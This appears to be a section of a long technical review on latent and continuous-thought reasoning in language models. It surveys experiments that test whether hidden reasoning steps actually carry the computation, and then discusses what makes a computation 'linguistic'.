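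The steps are serial, because the model cannot reach F in the third thought until it has reached E in the second. But within each step, it extends all the routes at once. In Dennett's account, one draft is promoted at a time, whereas this model does not have to pick a single node until it answers.

(The search is not the shallowest possible either. A transformer whose depth grows with log *n* can also solve the problem, as Merrill and Sabharwal showed, so *D* steps in sequence are a feature of this method and not of the task.)

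Training can produce something similar. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer Coconut model on ProsQA puzzles with three or four steps, and it solved nearly all of them. A two-layer model with written reasoning solved about 75%, and one with 12 layers solved 83%. As in the construction, the Coconut model's thoughts were more similar to the vectors of reachable nodes than to those of unreachable ones. But the weights were unequal, with more weight on the most recently reached nodes than on older ones, and the most on nodes along the correct route.

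That last preference could come from training on the correct route, so the researchers trained another model to name a random node at the right distance in each stage. It also solved nearly all the puzzles. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) suggests why such a spread develops. In a simplified model, the strength with which a thought picks out matching arrows stays limited during training, so no single route takes over.

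Hao and colleagues had earlier seen signs of a search in the original Coconut when they interrupted its latent mode and made it continue in words. After one thought, the most probable next category was "lempus", at 0.33. After two, it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which follows from a different first step, so the model had evidently not committed to "lempus". But Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, found similar patterns in a model with pause tokens instead of thoughts, so the patterns don't establish that the feedback loop performs the search.

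### Short solutions and long ones

Most successes with continuous thoughts on mathematics come from training on very short solutions. In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) tested whether these successes carry over to longer solutions. They compared CODI with their own method, C-MTP, which is closer to soft thinking. C-MTP predicts several words of the solution at once, samples them, and feeds back the average of their vectors.

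The table shows the percentage of correct answers for a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters. C-MTP averages two tokens at a time. CODI uses six thoughts in the first two rows and ten, its best setting on these problems, in the other rows.

| Training solutions | Average length of written reasoning | Written reasoning | CODI | C-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, bare expressions | 27 tokens | 61.9 | 53.0 | 53.3 |
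| GSM8K, short sentences | 70 tokens | 53.7 | 47.8 | 43.5 |
| GSM8K, solutions by a language model | 174 tokens | 44.0 | 28.4 | 35.2 |
| MATH, harder competition-style problems | 350 tokens | 23.8 | 9.9 | 7.4 |

CODI keeps 86% of the accuracy of written reasoning in the first row and 42% in the last. It keeps an even smaller share on MATH with a Qwen model of 1.5 billion parameters, where written reasoning scores about 53% and CODI scores 14.5%. The rows differ in training data as well as length, so the fairest comparisons are within a row.

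More thoughts did not help much. On MATH, the Llama model scored 8.5% with six thoughts, 9.9% with ten and 7.9% with 20. Twenty thoughts provide far more serial depth than six, so the problem is probably that the model has not learned to use the available steps, rather than that it has too few.

The short GSM8K solutions may also make these methods look better than they are. Yerram and colleagues found that more than half of the training problems reduce to just 100 patterns of calculation. In their tests on patterns absent from the training data, CODI solved 27% of three-step problems and 14% of four-step ones, while C-MTP solved 43% and 24%. They count LOTUS, the looped method that scored within a point of written reasoning, among the work that relies mainly on short, structured solutions.

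Training with Coconut or CODI is also slow, because the program has to finish computing each thought before it can start the next. A written solution is known in advance, so the program can process every position in one pass. The researchers estimate that a training step takes about twice as long for CODI as for C-MTP.

All these results come from supervised training on mathematics, using models with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Much larger models, or models trained by rewarding correct answers, might do better.

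### Why exact calculation may suffer

In *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Zou, Xiong and Liu (2026) attribute the mixed record to a trade-off. They argue that a model that keeps its options open can explore but calculates less reliably.

Suppose a model has worked out 51, but its hidden state leans slightly towards 52. If the model writes "51", the input to the next pass is the exact vector for 51, without that error. If the model feeds back the hidden state instead, the error stays in the input, and later steps may enlarge it or add new ones.

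If each step multiplies existing errors by a factor *L* and adds a fresh error of average squared size *s*, the expected squared error after *M* steps is

*s* × (1 − *L*^(2*M*)) / (1 − *L*²)

With six thoughts and *L* = 1.2, this comes to about 18 times *s*. With *L* = 0.8, it is about 2.6 times *s*, and it stays below 2.8 times *s* however many thoughts follow. Zou and colleagues stress that errors accumulate in both cases, but in the second they soon level off. So the formula doesn't show that long chains of vectors must fail, because the outcome depends on *L*, which training could change.

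They also added random noise to GPT-2 models. The accuracy of written reasoning on GSM8K held steady up to some level of noise and then dropped sharply, while Coconut's fell from the start. Coconut was less sensitive to noise on ProsQA, where the answer is one of two categories and doesn't depend on an exact number. This supports the account of how errors spread, though added noise may not resemble a model's own mistakes.

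The claim about exploration has weaker support. Zou and colleagues attribute Coconut's 97.0% on ProsQA to its continuous thoughts keeping alternatives open, but they leave out the variants that scored 95.5% and 96.6% without any continuous thoughts. They also argue on theoretical grounds that a curriculum is necessary, but CODI does well without one. Both Coconut and CODI were guided by written solutions during training, so although they may reason without words, they learned to reason from text.

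C-MTP samples real words at each step, but its mistakes still accumulate because a wrong digit stays in the input for every later step. When Yerram and colleagues supplied all the correct steps and left the model to produce only the answer, it recovered 88% to 95% of the accuracy of written reasoning on the short-sentence problems. Most of the lost accuracy therefore came from wrong steps, and little came from averaging the word vectors.

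A system can also clean up a state without using words. The one-instruction computer in the previous section rounds its numbers on every loop, and the graph search removes faint nodes after every thought. But people designed both of these steps by hand, and a trained model may not discover such a step. *SCOPE* (2026) describes a system that had to apply a series of operations to a hidden state. With pure vector feedback, it scored between 0.01 and 0.06 beyond two steps, and its developers concluded that the state had to return to discrete symbols to be preserved. Other systems combine vectors and words. *ThinkRouter* (2026), for example, switches between written words and mixtures of word vectors as it reasons.

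## Do continuous thoughts carry the reasoning? Tests by intervention

A model that produces six continuous thoughts and then a correct answer may have solved the problem in six steps, as the architecture allows, but there are at least four other explanations. The model may have worked out the answer while processing the question, before the first thought. The thoughts may be filler, which helps by giving the model extra positions regardless of the vectors they hold. Training on written solutions may have changed the weights so that the model no longer needs the intermediate steps. Or the questions may contain surface cues that let the model guess the answer.

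These explanations predict different results when researchers interfere with the thoughts. If the answer was ready early, or the weights make the thoughts unnecessary, removing the thoughts should barely affect accuracy. If the thoughts are filler, removing them should lower accuracy, but replacing them with other vectors should not. If the model relies on surface cues, it should fail when the cues change. And if the thoughts hold results specific to the problem, swapping in thoughts from a different problem should lead to a wrong answer.

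### Removing the thoughts

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, stopped latent reasoning early in Coconut and CODI models based on GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama. The models normally produced six thoughts. On the logic puzzles ProntoQA and ProsQA, they almost always gave the same answer without any thoughts. On school mathematics (GSM8K), every model needed at least some of the thoughts.

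The researchers then trained models to answer in three ways with the same weights: immediately, after written reasoning, or after continuous thoughts. On the logic puzzles, Coconut scored the same with continuous thoughts as without them, and CODI's scores differed by at most 0.4 points. This fits the earlier evidence that Coconut's lead on ProsQA comes mostly from its training. On GSM8K, continuous thoughts raised accuracy by 5.9 points in one of the four models, and by less than a point or not at all in the others.

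Aswal and colleagues removed the thoughts from several versions of GPT-2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training | ProsQA | Without thoughts | GSM8K | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0 | 97.8 | 35.7 | 7.7 |
| CODI | 80.0 | 80.0 | 41.8 | 25.6 |
| Coconut's curriculum with pause tokens | 95.4 | 95.6 | 26.4 | 21.4 |
| Coconut with stages of the curriculum mixed | 96.0 | 91.8 | 30.8 | 39.1 |

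Coconut's fall to 7.7% exaggerates how much the thoughts contribute. GPT-2 scores about 17% on GSM8K when trained only to answer immediately, so part of the fall must come from the model being in an unfamiliar situation. The model with the mixed curriculum did better without thoughts, possibly because it started writing out its working again. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, saw a similarly trained model go back to writing out its working when they gave it fewer thoughts.

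Aswal and colleagues also ran the models on one question, replaced some hidden states with those from a run on another question, and checked whether this produced the other run's output. On GSM8K, replacing all the thoughts together did this better than replacing any other positions for Coconut and CODI. This is good evidence that the thoughts carry information the answer depends on. But replacing single thoughts had little effect, so the result doesn't show that the thoughts form a sequence. On ProsQA, replacing the thoughts had no effect.

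A model can have two routes to an answer and use one when the other is removed, so its continuous thoughts may influence the answer even if it can answer without them. Aswal and colleagues could change Coconut's answers on ProsQA by greatly amplifying certain directions in its thoughts. Amplifying random directions had less effect. They conclude that the thoughts' influence is a matter of degree. But amplification shows only that the thoughts can affect the answer, not that they normally do.

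### Why a readable pattern is not enough

In arithmetic, the logit lens often shows the expected steps in the thoughts. Dilgren and Wiegreffe decoded the thoughts for a problem about the total time spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The top reading was 30 at an early thought, 40 at a later one and 70 at the last. Depending on the model, they could recover a complete correct solution for up to 65% to 93% of the GSM8K problems that the model had answered correctly.

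A model may not use a readable value in its later computation. Aswal and colleagues found written intermediate values more often in the pause-token model than in CODI, although the pause-token model had no feedback loop and scored 15 points lower on GSM8K.

The search-like pattern on ProsQA, which the pause-token model also shows, is no more conclusive. In a model trained with a mixed curriculum, the probability on the correct route fell with depth instead of rising, but the model still solved 96% of the puzzles.

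Cui and colleagues used their own version of Coconut to test on GSM8K whether continuous thoughts search many routes at once. They replaced the first few steps of a solution with thoughts, then sampled the rest 100 times. The model reached an average of 28 different final answers after one thought and 16 after five, compared with 9 after one written step and 1 after five. The thoughts kept more possibilities open than words did, but the number fell with more thoughts, whereas a search that extends every route at once should accumulate possibilities. The most common of the 100 answers was also correct no more often after five thoughts than after five written steps.

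### Swapping thoughts between questions

In *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025; not the team behind soft thinking) trained four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with Coconut, then swapped the five continuous thoughts between questions from the general knowledge test MMLU. This changed 8–23% of the answers, but accuracy changed by at most 3.4 percentage points. Swapping written reasoning instead lowered accuracy from 63–75% to 24–43%.

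They conclude that the thoughts are placeholders, but the experiment gives little evidence about tasks that need several steps. They had used ProntoQA's logic puzzles to teach the models to use continuous thoughts, and MMLU mostly tests other things, so the thoughts may have had nothing useful to carry on MMLU questions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could come to rely on surface cues. They trained a Llama model with Coconut on questions that each followed a passage related to the correct answer. The model scored nearly 100% with such passages, 13% without them, and almost zero when the passage pointed to a wrong answer. A model trained without the passages scored a little above 60% in all three cases. A Coconut model can therefore learn to depend on cues, but the researchers did not train a comparable model to reason in words throughout, so the test doesn't show whether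 continuous thoughts make this more likely.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach the opposite conclusion, that continuous thoughts are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. They studied Coconut and CODI in models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear map from the thoughts to the model's hidden states at the end of each written step. The map raised the thoughts' cosine similarity to those states by 0.61, on a scale where vectors that point the same way score 1. The most likely word read from a thought matched the written step 38% of the time.

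Some of that similarity could come from what all such hidden states have in common, so the interventions are a better test. They had these effects:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all thoughts | 10.7% |
| Remove all but the first | 8.7% |
| Transplant all thoughts from another problem | 2.5% |
| Transplant written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |
| Turn an early thought towards a stored vector from a similar problem | 21.5% |
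| Move an early thought in the direction that makes the correct answer likelier | 24.1% |

Hardly any of the transplants shifted the model enough to change its answer. Chang and colleagues still take them as evidence that thoughts transfer a plan, because 48.3% shifted the model towards the other problem's answer, compared with 30% for written reasoning. But about half of random shifts would be expected to go that way. Transplanting hidden states at meaningless dots had a larger effect in DeepSeek V3, though on different questions.

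The targeted edits show that researchers can steer a model by changing its thoughts. Chang and colleagues used such edits to raise accuracy on mathematics by 0.4 to 1.8 points. However, an edit designed to change the answer may succeed even if the thoughts normally have little influence on it. In more direct tests of whether the model uses the content of its thoughts, the favourable study by Chang and colleagues found a smaller effect than the sceptical one by Zhang and colleagues.

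### A chess model before and after reinforcement learning

Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves. Four continuous thoughts replaced the first two of the five sections in the training explanations. Reinforcement learning then rewarded legal moves, with larger rewards for good moves than for bad ones. The share of legal moves on 100 test positions rose from 48% to 61%, and false claims of checkmate fell from 19 to zero. The model did not find the best move more often.

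Kshirsagar interfered with the thoughts before and after reinforcement learning and compared the results with those for Switch. Switch is a latent reasoner based on Qwen3-8B and was tested on mathematics. The chess columns give the percentage of legal moves. The Switch column starts at 100% because it covers only problems that Switch had solved using its latent steps.

| Thoughts | Chess, before | Chess, after | Switch |
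|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 48 | 58 | 100 |
| Random vectors of the usual size | 48 | 60 | 90.5 |
| Removed | 44 | 57 | 81.0 |
| All zeros | 1 | 9 | 33.3 |

(The 58% is a rerun of the model that scored 61%.)

Switch's developers concluded that its latent steps contribute to its answers, while Kshirsagar concluded from a similar pattern that the chess model doesn't use the content of its thoughts. Differences in scoring may explain part of this disagreement. On problems that a model has already solved, changing the answer can only lower the score, but in chess, an intervention can also raise the score by turning an illegal move into a legal one.

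The chess model's thoughts also varied little between board positions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.99. Small differences between vectors can still carry information, but random vectors worked just as well, so the model evidently did not use any such information. Kshirsagar suggests that the benefit of latent training ended up in the weights. The evidence comes from one training run, and the model still wrote three sections of explanation after its thoughts, so it could have done much of its reasoning in that text.

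Replacing the thoughts with zeros did far more damage than removing them. The model never receives a vector of zeros in training, so this input can break the computation without showing what the thoughts contained.

### Task, training, size and test

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of task. With the same training method and base model, removing the thoughts makes almost no difference on ProsQA but a large difference on GSM8K. Logic puzzles like ProsQA are evidently a poor test of continuous thoughts, although they provided some of the best-known evidence for them.

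Training also matters. Cui and colleagues tested models based on a 1-billion-parameter Llama by adding random noise roughly a hundred times as large as the thoughts themselves. SIM-CoT trains each thought so that a decoder can reconstruct a written step from it, and CoLaR trains each thought to match an average of several written tokens. Coconut and CODI give individual thoughts less guidance.

| Method | GSM8K | With noise | ProsQA | With noise |
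|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 37.0 | 20.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| CODI | 55.6 | 27.5 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| SIM-CoT | 56.0 | 10.1 | 100.0 | 97.6 |
| CoLaR | 25.2 | 3.3 | 98.2 | 60.9 |
| Written reasoning | 61.7 | 0.0 | 90.6 | 0.4 |

The models with more guidance depended more on their thoughts, but they were not always more accurate. CoLaR had the lowest score on GSM8K even without noise.

Model size may also matter. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) set one thought at a time to zero in Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters. Stronger models changed their answers less often, possibly because they can do more of the reasoning while processing the question. This could explain why Chang and colleagues saw few answers change in their 3- to 8-billion-parameter models, even on mathematics, though their tests also differed from those on GPT-2.

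Most of these models are tiny by current standards, and researchers trained them on one narrow kind of problem with four to six continuous thoughts. A large model trained with continuous thoughts throughout might depend on them much more.

### Following a calculation with known steps

Continuous thoughts need not form a chain, even when the answer depends on them. Li and colleagues measured how changing one step affected the predictions read from later steps. In written reasoning on GSM8K, the strongest effect was usually on the next step. With continuous thoughts, the strongest effect often skipped the next step, and changing an early thought sometimes affected the last one most. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the test used zeros.

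Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, used a task in which every intermediate value is known. The model receives a list of numbers and starts with the first. At each later number *x*, it updates its running value *s* by the rule

*s*(new) = *s* × *x* + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 50. From 3, 4, 7, the running value goes from 3 to 13, and then to 92, which leaves 42.

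The researchers trained a three-layer transformer with CODI, using six thoughts. With two updates, they could use the logit lens to read the intermediate value, 13 in the example, at all six thoughts. The answer also depended on this value. When the researchers changed the second number and restored the original hidden state at the marker before the first thought, the model recovered the original answer every time. Restoring the first thought worked about 80% of the time, and restoring the third or any later thought never worked.

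So the model had computed the 13 before its first thought, in an ordinary forward pass. It used the early thoughts to pass that value on, and combined it with the last number only when it produced the answer. The thoughts carried part of the reasoning, but the model did not take one step per thought.

With three updates, the model formed both intermediate values. With four or more, only the last one or two values were readable, even in lists with 31 updates. Varying the number of thoughts from one to 20 made no difference.

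The model could skip most of the history because the task often discards information about earlier values. For example, multiplying any whole number by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 can give only 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, so most of the information in the earlier value is lost. Of the multipliers from 1 to 49, 29 lose information in this way, so the last few numbers often come close to determining the answer. With a prime number such as 41 in place of 50, no multiplier from 1 to 40 loses information. Accuracy dropped sharply when the task used a prime, and the late intermediate values could no longer be read from the thoughts.

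### What would establish a serial process

A convincing test would use a task like the prime version, in which every number matters and the researchers know each intermediate value. The model should solve it with continuous thoughts, but not without them, and not with pause tokens after the same training. Otherwise the thoughts might be unnecessary, or might only provide extra positions.

The values should also appear in order, and each should produce the next. With 41 as the divisor, the list 3, 4, 7, 6 gives the running values 13, 10 and 20, so the first thought should hold 13, the second should hold 10, and the answer should be 20. If researchers replace the first thought with one from a run on 24, 4, 7, 6, where the first running value is 15, the second thought should change to 24, because 15 × 7 + 1 = 106, which leaves a remainder of 24. The answer should then change to 22. If they also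 put back the original second thought, the answer should return to 20. If it doesn't, the first thought is affecting the answer by a route that doesn't go through the second.

A model could fail this test and still reason in its continuous thoughts, for example by combining several updates in parallel. Passing it would show that the model computes serially, at least on lists of that length.

The process should also work on lists longer than those in the training data. A model trained only on lists of up to six numbers should handle twelve when given more thoughts. The values should still appear in order, and each swap should still change the later values as the rule predicts. A model that had learned a separate shortcut for each length would not have one for twelve numbers.

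## What makes a computation linguistic

Even if a model passed that test in full, its reasoning might be linguistic in some senses and not in others. People call a process linguistic for at least five reasons: it runs on words, it runs on discrete symbols of another kind, its states have syntax, it comes from training on language, or people can translate its states into words.

### Five senses of the word

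Written reasoning is linguistic in the simplest sense because its vehicles are words. A vehicle is the physical thing that carries content, such as an ink mark, a sound or a vector in a computer's memory.

Discrete symbols come from a fixed stock of types, and small variations don't turn one type into another, so a badly written 7 is still a 7. Digits and chess notation are discrete, but they aren't words. Discreteness removes the error when a model writes "51" from a hidden state that leans slightly towards 52.

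A system has syntax if it combines parts into wholes by rules, and the arrangement of the parts affects what the whole means. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of "Louise called Abdel" and "Abdel called Louise", which have the same parts but different meanings. It also compares the phrase "a red dog" with a picture of one. The word "red" is easy to remove from the phrase, but in the picture the same patch shows both the colour and the dog's shape.

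The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* (1975) that all thinking has syntax. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* (1998) explains that, on this view, mental operations respond only to the syntactic properties of the representations they work on. So the process itself has to use the structure of its states, and it isn't enough that an observer can parse them. Fodor's language of thought, Mentalese, is not a language that people speak, so thinking in it involves syntax but no words.

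A process can also be linguistic because the system learned it by training on language. Rothschild (2024) argues in *Language and Thought* that AI systems reason well across many subjects only if they have trained extensively on language. He thinks this is because language leaves out irrelevant detail, which makes inference manageable. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes about 200 bits, while a 15-second video of the theft takes about 12 million. He presents the claim as empirical, and a system that learned to reason broadly from video alone would refute it. The claim is only about training, so even if it is true, a trained system may not need words when it runs.

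Translatability is the weakest of the five criteria. A thermometer's state can be translated into "it is 20 degrees", but nobody would call a thermometer linguistic. A translation also depends on the translator, who may add meaning that wasn't in the original.

A computation can have some of these properties without the others. The one-instruction computer, a looped transformer built by hand, rounds its entries to discrete values. The order of the three addresses in an instruction matters, and a reader can put each instruction into English. But the computer contains no words and learned nothing from language. Coconut learned from text, but the vectors it feeds back are neither words nor discrete symbols.

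### Reasoning in 64 new tokens

In *Thinking Without Words*, Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026) trained language models to reason in a reserved vocabulary of 64 abstract tokens. The tokens are named with letters, such as F or BB, and begin with random vectors, so they have no meaning for the model at first. The model can write up to 128 of them before it answers in ordinary text.

Training has three parts:

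1. The model processes a question, a written solution, a row of abstract tokens and the answer, in that order. The abstract tokens can attend to the written solution, but the answer cannot. Anything the answer gains from the solution has to pass through the abstract tokens.
2. The researchers take the written solution away. The model writes abstract tokens from the question alone, then trains on those tokens followed by the correct answer.
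3. After three rounds of the first two parts, reinforcement learning begins. The model tries several sequences of abstract tokens on each question, another language model scores the responses, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

The table shows results for Qwen3-8B. MATH-500 and AIME are sets of competition mathematics problems, and AIME is the harder set. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts. The HotpotQA score measures overlap with the correct answer, and the other two scores are percentages of correct answers. The token counts are averages and include the tokens in the answer.

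| Method | MATH-500 | Tokens | HotpotQA | Tokens | AIME 2025 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.4 | 1,205 | 51.1 | 527 | 23.3 | 3,981 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6 | 142 | 49.0 | 173 | – | – |
| Written reasoning | 92.6 | 1,671 | 58.1 | 735 | 25.6 | 9,343 |
| Abstract tokens, before reinforcement learning | 88.0 | 173 | 53.7 | 174 | 20.0 | 2,195 |
| Abstract tokens, full training | 90.8 | 144 | 58.8 | 171 | 24.4 | 3,438 |

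On MATH-500, models using abstract tokens score within two points of written reasoning and generate less than a tenth as many tokens. The larger Qwen3-32B scores 94.6% with abstract tokens and 95.0% with written reasoning. The researchers switched off these models' built-in mode for long reasoning, so the comparison is with written solutions of moderate length.

The AIME result is less impressive than it looks, because the model presumably did much of its working in words. It can write at most 128 abstract tokens, so more than 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens must be ordinary text. On MATH-500, the whole output averages 144 tokens, which left little room for working in words.

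Abstract tokens might still be an elaborate kind of filler. Varying the size of their vocabulary tests this better than comparing them with pause tokens, because the models that scored low with pause tokens had different training. With only one abstract token, the model can choose only when to stop. Scores on HotpotQA rose steadily as the vocabulary grew from one token to 64, then fell with larger vocabularies. So the choice of token probably carries information, at most 6 bits per token and 768 bits in a full row of 128. Models that write ordinary filler have shown no sign of such a code, but the training here encouraged one. Like written words, the tokens also add steps in sequence.

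Some of the information may reach the answer through the keys and values stored at the abstract tokens' positions, rather than through the tokens themselves. In the first round of training, the researchers picked the tokens at random, so any information about the solution that the answer drew from those positions had to come from the keys and values. If the trained model still relies on them, its reasoning is only partly in the symbols.

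It is also unclear whether the tokens have syntax. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%, about what the model scored before any of this training. They take the drop as evidence that the model learned to compose the tokens. But order also matters in a telephone number, which has no phrases. Better evidence would be a group of tokens that makes the same contribution wherever it appears, as "red" does in "red dog" and "red car".

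The model also uses a few tokens very often and most of them rarely, much as people use words. This is weak evidence that the tokens form a language, since typing letters and spaces at random produces "words" with a similar distribution.

### Symbols with a translator

In *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used discrete tokens that can be translated into text. (Some of the team also worked on *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*.) They turned written solutions into pictures of text and used an image-reading network to compress each picture into a few vectors. They then replaced each vector with the nearest of about 10,000 stored vectors, each of which served as a new token. A language model learned to write these tokens before its answer, and a separate decoder learned to turn them back into text.

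In one problem, someone runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The decoder produced "3\*60 = 180 miles in a sprint" and then 180 × 3 = 540 miles, and the model answered 540. The arithmetic is right, but the decoded text says miles instead of metres and gives the total for three sprints as the length of one. In another problem, the decoder called Eliza "Ethan".

Chang and colleagues regard such slips as trivial, and they may be right. But the decoder writes fluent English whatever it receives, so a reader can't tell from the text alone which details came from the tokens. The training also rewarded the model when another language model could reach the right answer from the decoded text, so the tokens are translatable partly because the researchers trained them to be.

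Reasoning with these tokens is also less accurate than reasoning in words. On school mathematics (GSM8K), Qwen3-4B scored 62.2% with about six of them and 83.1% with written solutions of about 120 tokens. Still, both systems use discrete tokens that aren't words, and only one has a decoder, so being discrete, being a word and having a known translation are separate properties.

### Traces that are about the wrong problem

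A perfect translation can also be useless. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch, without any natural language, to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. The models had a vocabulary of 944 symbols. Before giving a path, they output a trace in the style of A\*, a standard search method that explores the most promising squares first. Each entry in a trace gives a square's coordinates, the length of the path to it from the start and its estimated distance from the goal.

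The researchers then swapped the traces in the training data, so that each maze kept its correct path but came with a trace from a different maze. A model trained on paths alone solved 10.0% of new mazes, one trained with correct traces solved 79.9%, and one trained with swapped traces solved 83.3%. This last model never wrote a valid trace and regularly "explored" squares that were walls.

Anyone can translate such a trace into English sentence by sentence, but the sentences describe the maze incorrectly and don't explain how the model found its path. The trace may have helped by giving the model more positions to compute in, as filler dots do. Training a model with an equally long row of dots instead of the trace would test this.

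The effect may not carry over to models that already know language. When Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on the same task, with the traces written as English sentences, it got these percentages right:

| Type of maze | Paths alone | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 99.7 | 100.0 | 98.0 |
| Long corridors | 78.2 | 99.3 | 76.6 |
| Open caves | 61.5 | 53.4 | 38.1 |

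They describe these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones. But on all three types of maze in the table, swapped traces did worse than no trace, while correct traces helped a great deal on mazes with long corridors. Swapped traces did better than no trace only on one further type, where both scored below 1%. Nonsense can evidently help a model trained from scratch, but this doesn't show that the meaning of written reasoning makes no difference in a large language model.

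### Tokens as variables in a program

In some written reasoning, the content of particular tokens matters, but the sentences around them don't. In *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on long multiplication and on finding the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. Accuracy hardly changed when they reduced the multiplication steps to numbers and symbols, removing even words such as "carry".

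They also altered single numbers and let the model continue. In 8493 × 7, the first step gives 3 × 7 = 21, so the model writes 1 and carries 2. The next step is 9 × 7 + 2 = 65. When the researchers changed the carry to 4, that step became 67, and the model's product changed from 59,451 to 59,471, which is the correct result with a carry of 4. The token worked like a variable in a program, which stores a value for later steps to use.

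Not every token worked this way. In 7967 × 1, changing a carry from 0 to 9 altered the next digit but not the product, because the model had learned to copy a number when multiplying it by one.

Zhu and colleagues replaced each written number with a single vector. Accuracy stayed almost the same on multiplication but fell by nine points on one grid size. They conclude that the form in which the model stores a result doesn't matter much. This is true of whether the result is in words, but the experiment still uses symbols. Each vector is a discrete code with ten entries for each digit, exactly one of which is nonzero.

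A program variable also needs some surrounding structure, because a later step must find the right value among many. Removing the words left the numbers in their usual order, so the model could still use position to distinguish a carry from a digit of the product. The model may be using something like syntax, or only a list with fixed positions.

### Klein's argument that transformers lack syntax

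In *What do Language Models Model?*, Klein (2025) sorts the formats in which a system can hold information into three families. A sublinear format has no order, like letter tiles in a bag. A linear format has a single order, like a shopping list. A supralinear format has more structure, like a family tree. He argues that transformers are limited to linear formats, while human language needs supralinear ones, so transformers don't process language as people do, even when they read and write perfect English.

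Klein's first premise is that operations reveal format. It makes sense to sort a list but not a bag, so facts about what a transformer's operations can and can't change should show which format it has. But people build rich formats out of simple ones. A computer's memory is one long row of cells, but programs store family trees in it by writing the addresses of some cells inside others. Klein calls these derived formats and accepts that they count as formats. A model might therefore have learned to build a tree on top of operations that aren't designed for trees.

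Klein's premise about people rests on a long tradition in linguistics. Clauses nest inside one another, as in "the rat that the cat chased escaped", and Noam Chomsky argued in 1956 that a process that only steps from one word to the next cannot handle such patterns in general. But his argument concerns sentences of unlimited length, which nobody produces, and such a process can handle any fixed amount of nesting. One could also reverse Klein's reasoning and argue that if transformers manage so much with lists, perhaps people do too. Klein replies that evidence for richer formats comes from many areas of cognitive science, and that brains have to save energy, which structured formats make easier.

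The remaining premise, that transformers have at most a linear format, depends on the rule that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "To fish, you need a rod", "fish" is a verb, and in "To fish, you are a giant", it is a noun, but the reader can tell which only from the later words. In a language model, the hidden states at "fish" are identical in both sentences, because later words cannot change them. Parsing seems to require attaching later words to an earlier structure, and Klein infers that the model cannot do this.

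But the model could record the correct reading at a later position. At "giant", it can attend to "fish" and form a hidden state that represents "fish" as a noun, and every later position can use that state. Klein concedes that this would work in principle, but objects that each position would have to carry the whole structure so far, and he sees no obvious mechanism for that. That requirement seems too strong, since a later position can look up much of what it needs at earlier ones.

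Vectors can also hold structure. Aydede, in *Language of Thought*, discusses attempts by Paul Smolensky and others to give neural networks a combinatorial syntax. In Smolensky's scheme, a network stores "Louise called Abdel" as

*s* = *Louise* ⊗ *caller* + *Abdel* ⊗ *called*

where each name and each role is a vector, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other. Exchanging the names gives a different *s*. If the two role vectors have length one and are at right angles, multiplying *s* by *caller* gives back *Louise*. So a single hidden state can keep track of who called whom. It is a further question whether trained language models do anything similar.

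Klein's argument also applies to one forward pass. A model that writes "here 'fish' is a noun" can use that conclusion in later passes, starting from the bottom layer. Looping does not help in the same way, because tokens still cannot attend to later ones on any loop. Klein's examples come from the first GPT model, and he archived the paper as a draft he was not entirely happy with, though he stands by the general argument. The argument gives no firm reason to think that transformers lack syntax, but it is a reason not to infer syntax from grammatical output, since a model could produce such output from a format with much less structure.

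### Where each kind of reasoning stands

The table applies the five senses to whatever carries the intermediate steps, which isn't always the visible token. A dot is a discrete symbol, but the hidden states above it carry the information. A computation can count as "translatable" even if some of its states have no translation. For most correct answers to school mathematics problems, for instance, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could recover a written version of the continuous thoughts and check it by altering the question, but they could do this for only a minority of wrong answers. "Open" marks the cells that the evidence doesn't settle.

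| Reasoning | Words | Discrete symbols | Syntax | Learned from language | Translatable into words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Yes | Yes, though hidden states carry information too | The text has it; open for the computation | Yes | Already in words, which may misdescribe the computation |
| Dots | No | Only the dots, not the hidden states | Open | Yes in large language models; no in small ones trained only on number puzzles | Single numbers and names in two models; otherwise open |
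| Abstract tokens | No | Yes, though hidden states may carry part of the work | Open; order matters | Yes | Open for the 64-token vocabulary; roughly, for tokens made from pictures of text |
| Loops | No | No, except in the hand-built computer | Open in trained models | Yes in language models; no in the hand-built computer | Mostly in LOTUS, which trained for it; open in Huginn |
| Continuous thoughts | No | No | Open | Yes in language models; no in small ones trained only on graphs or sums | Often for short arithmetic; otherwise open |

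## Words found inside silent computation

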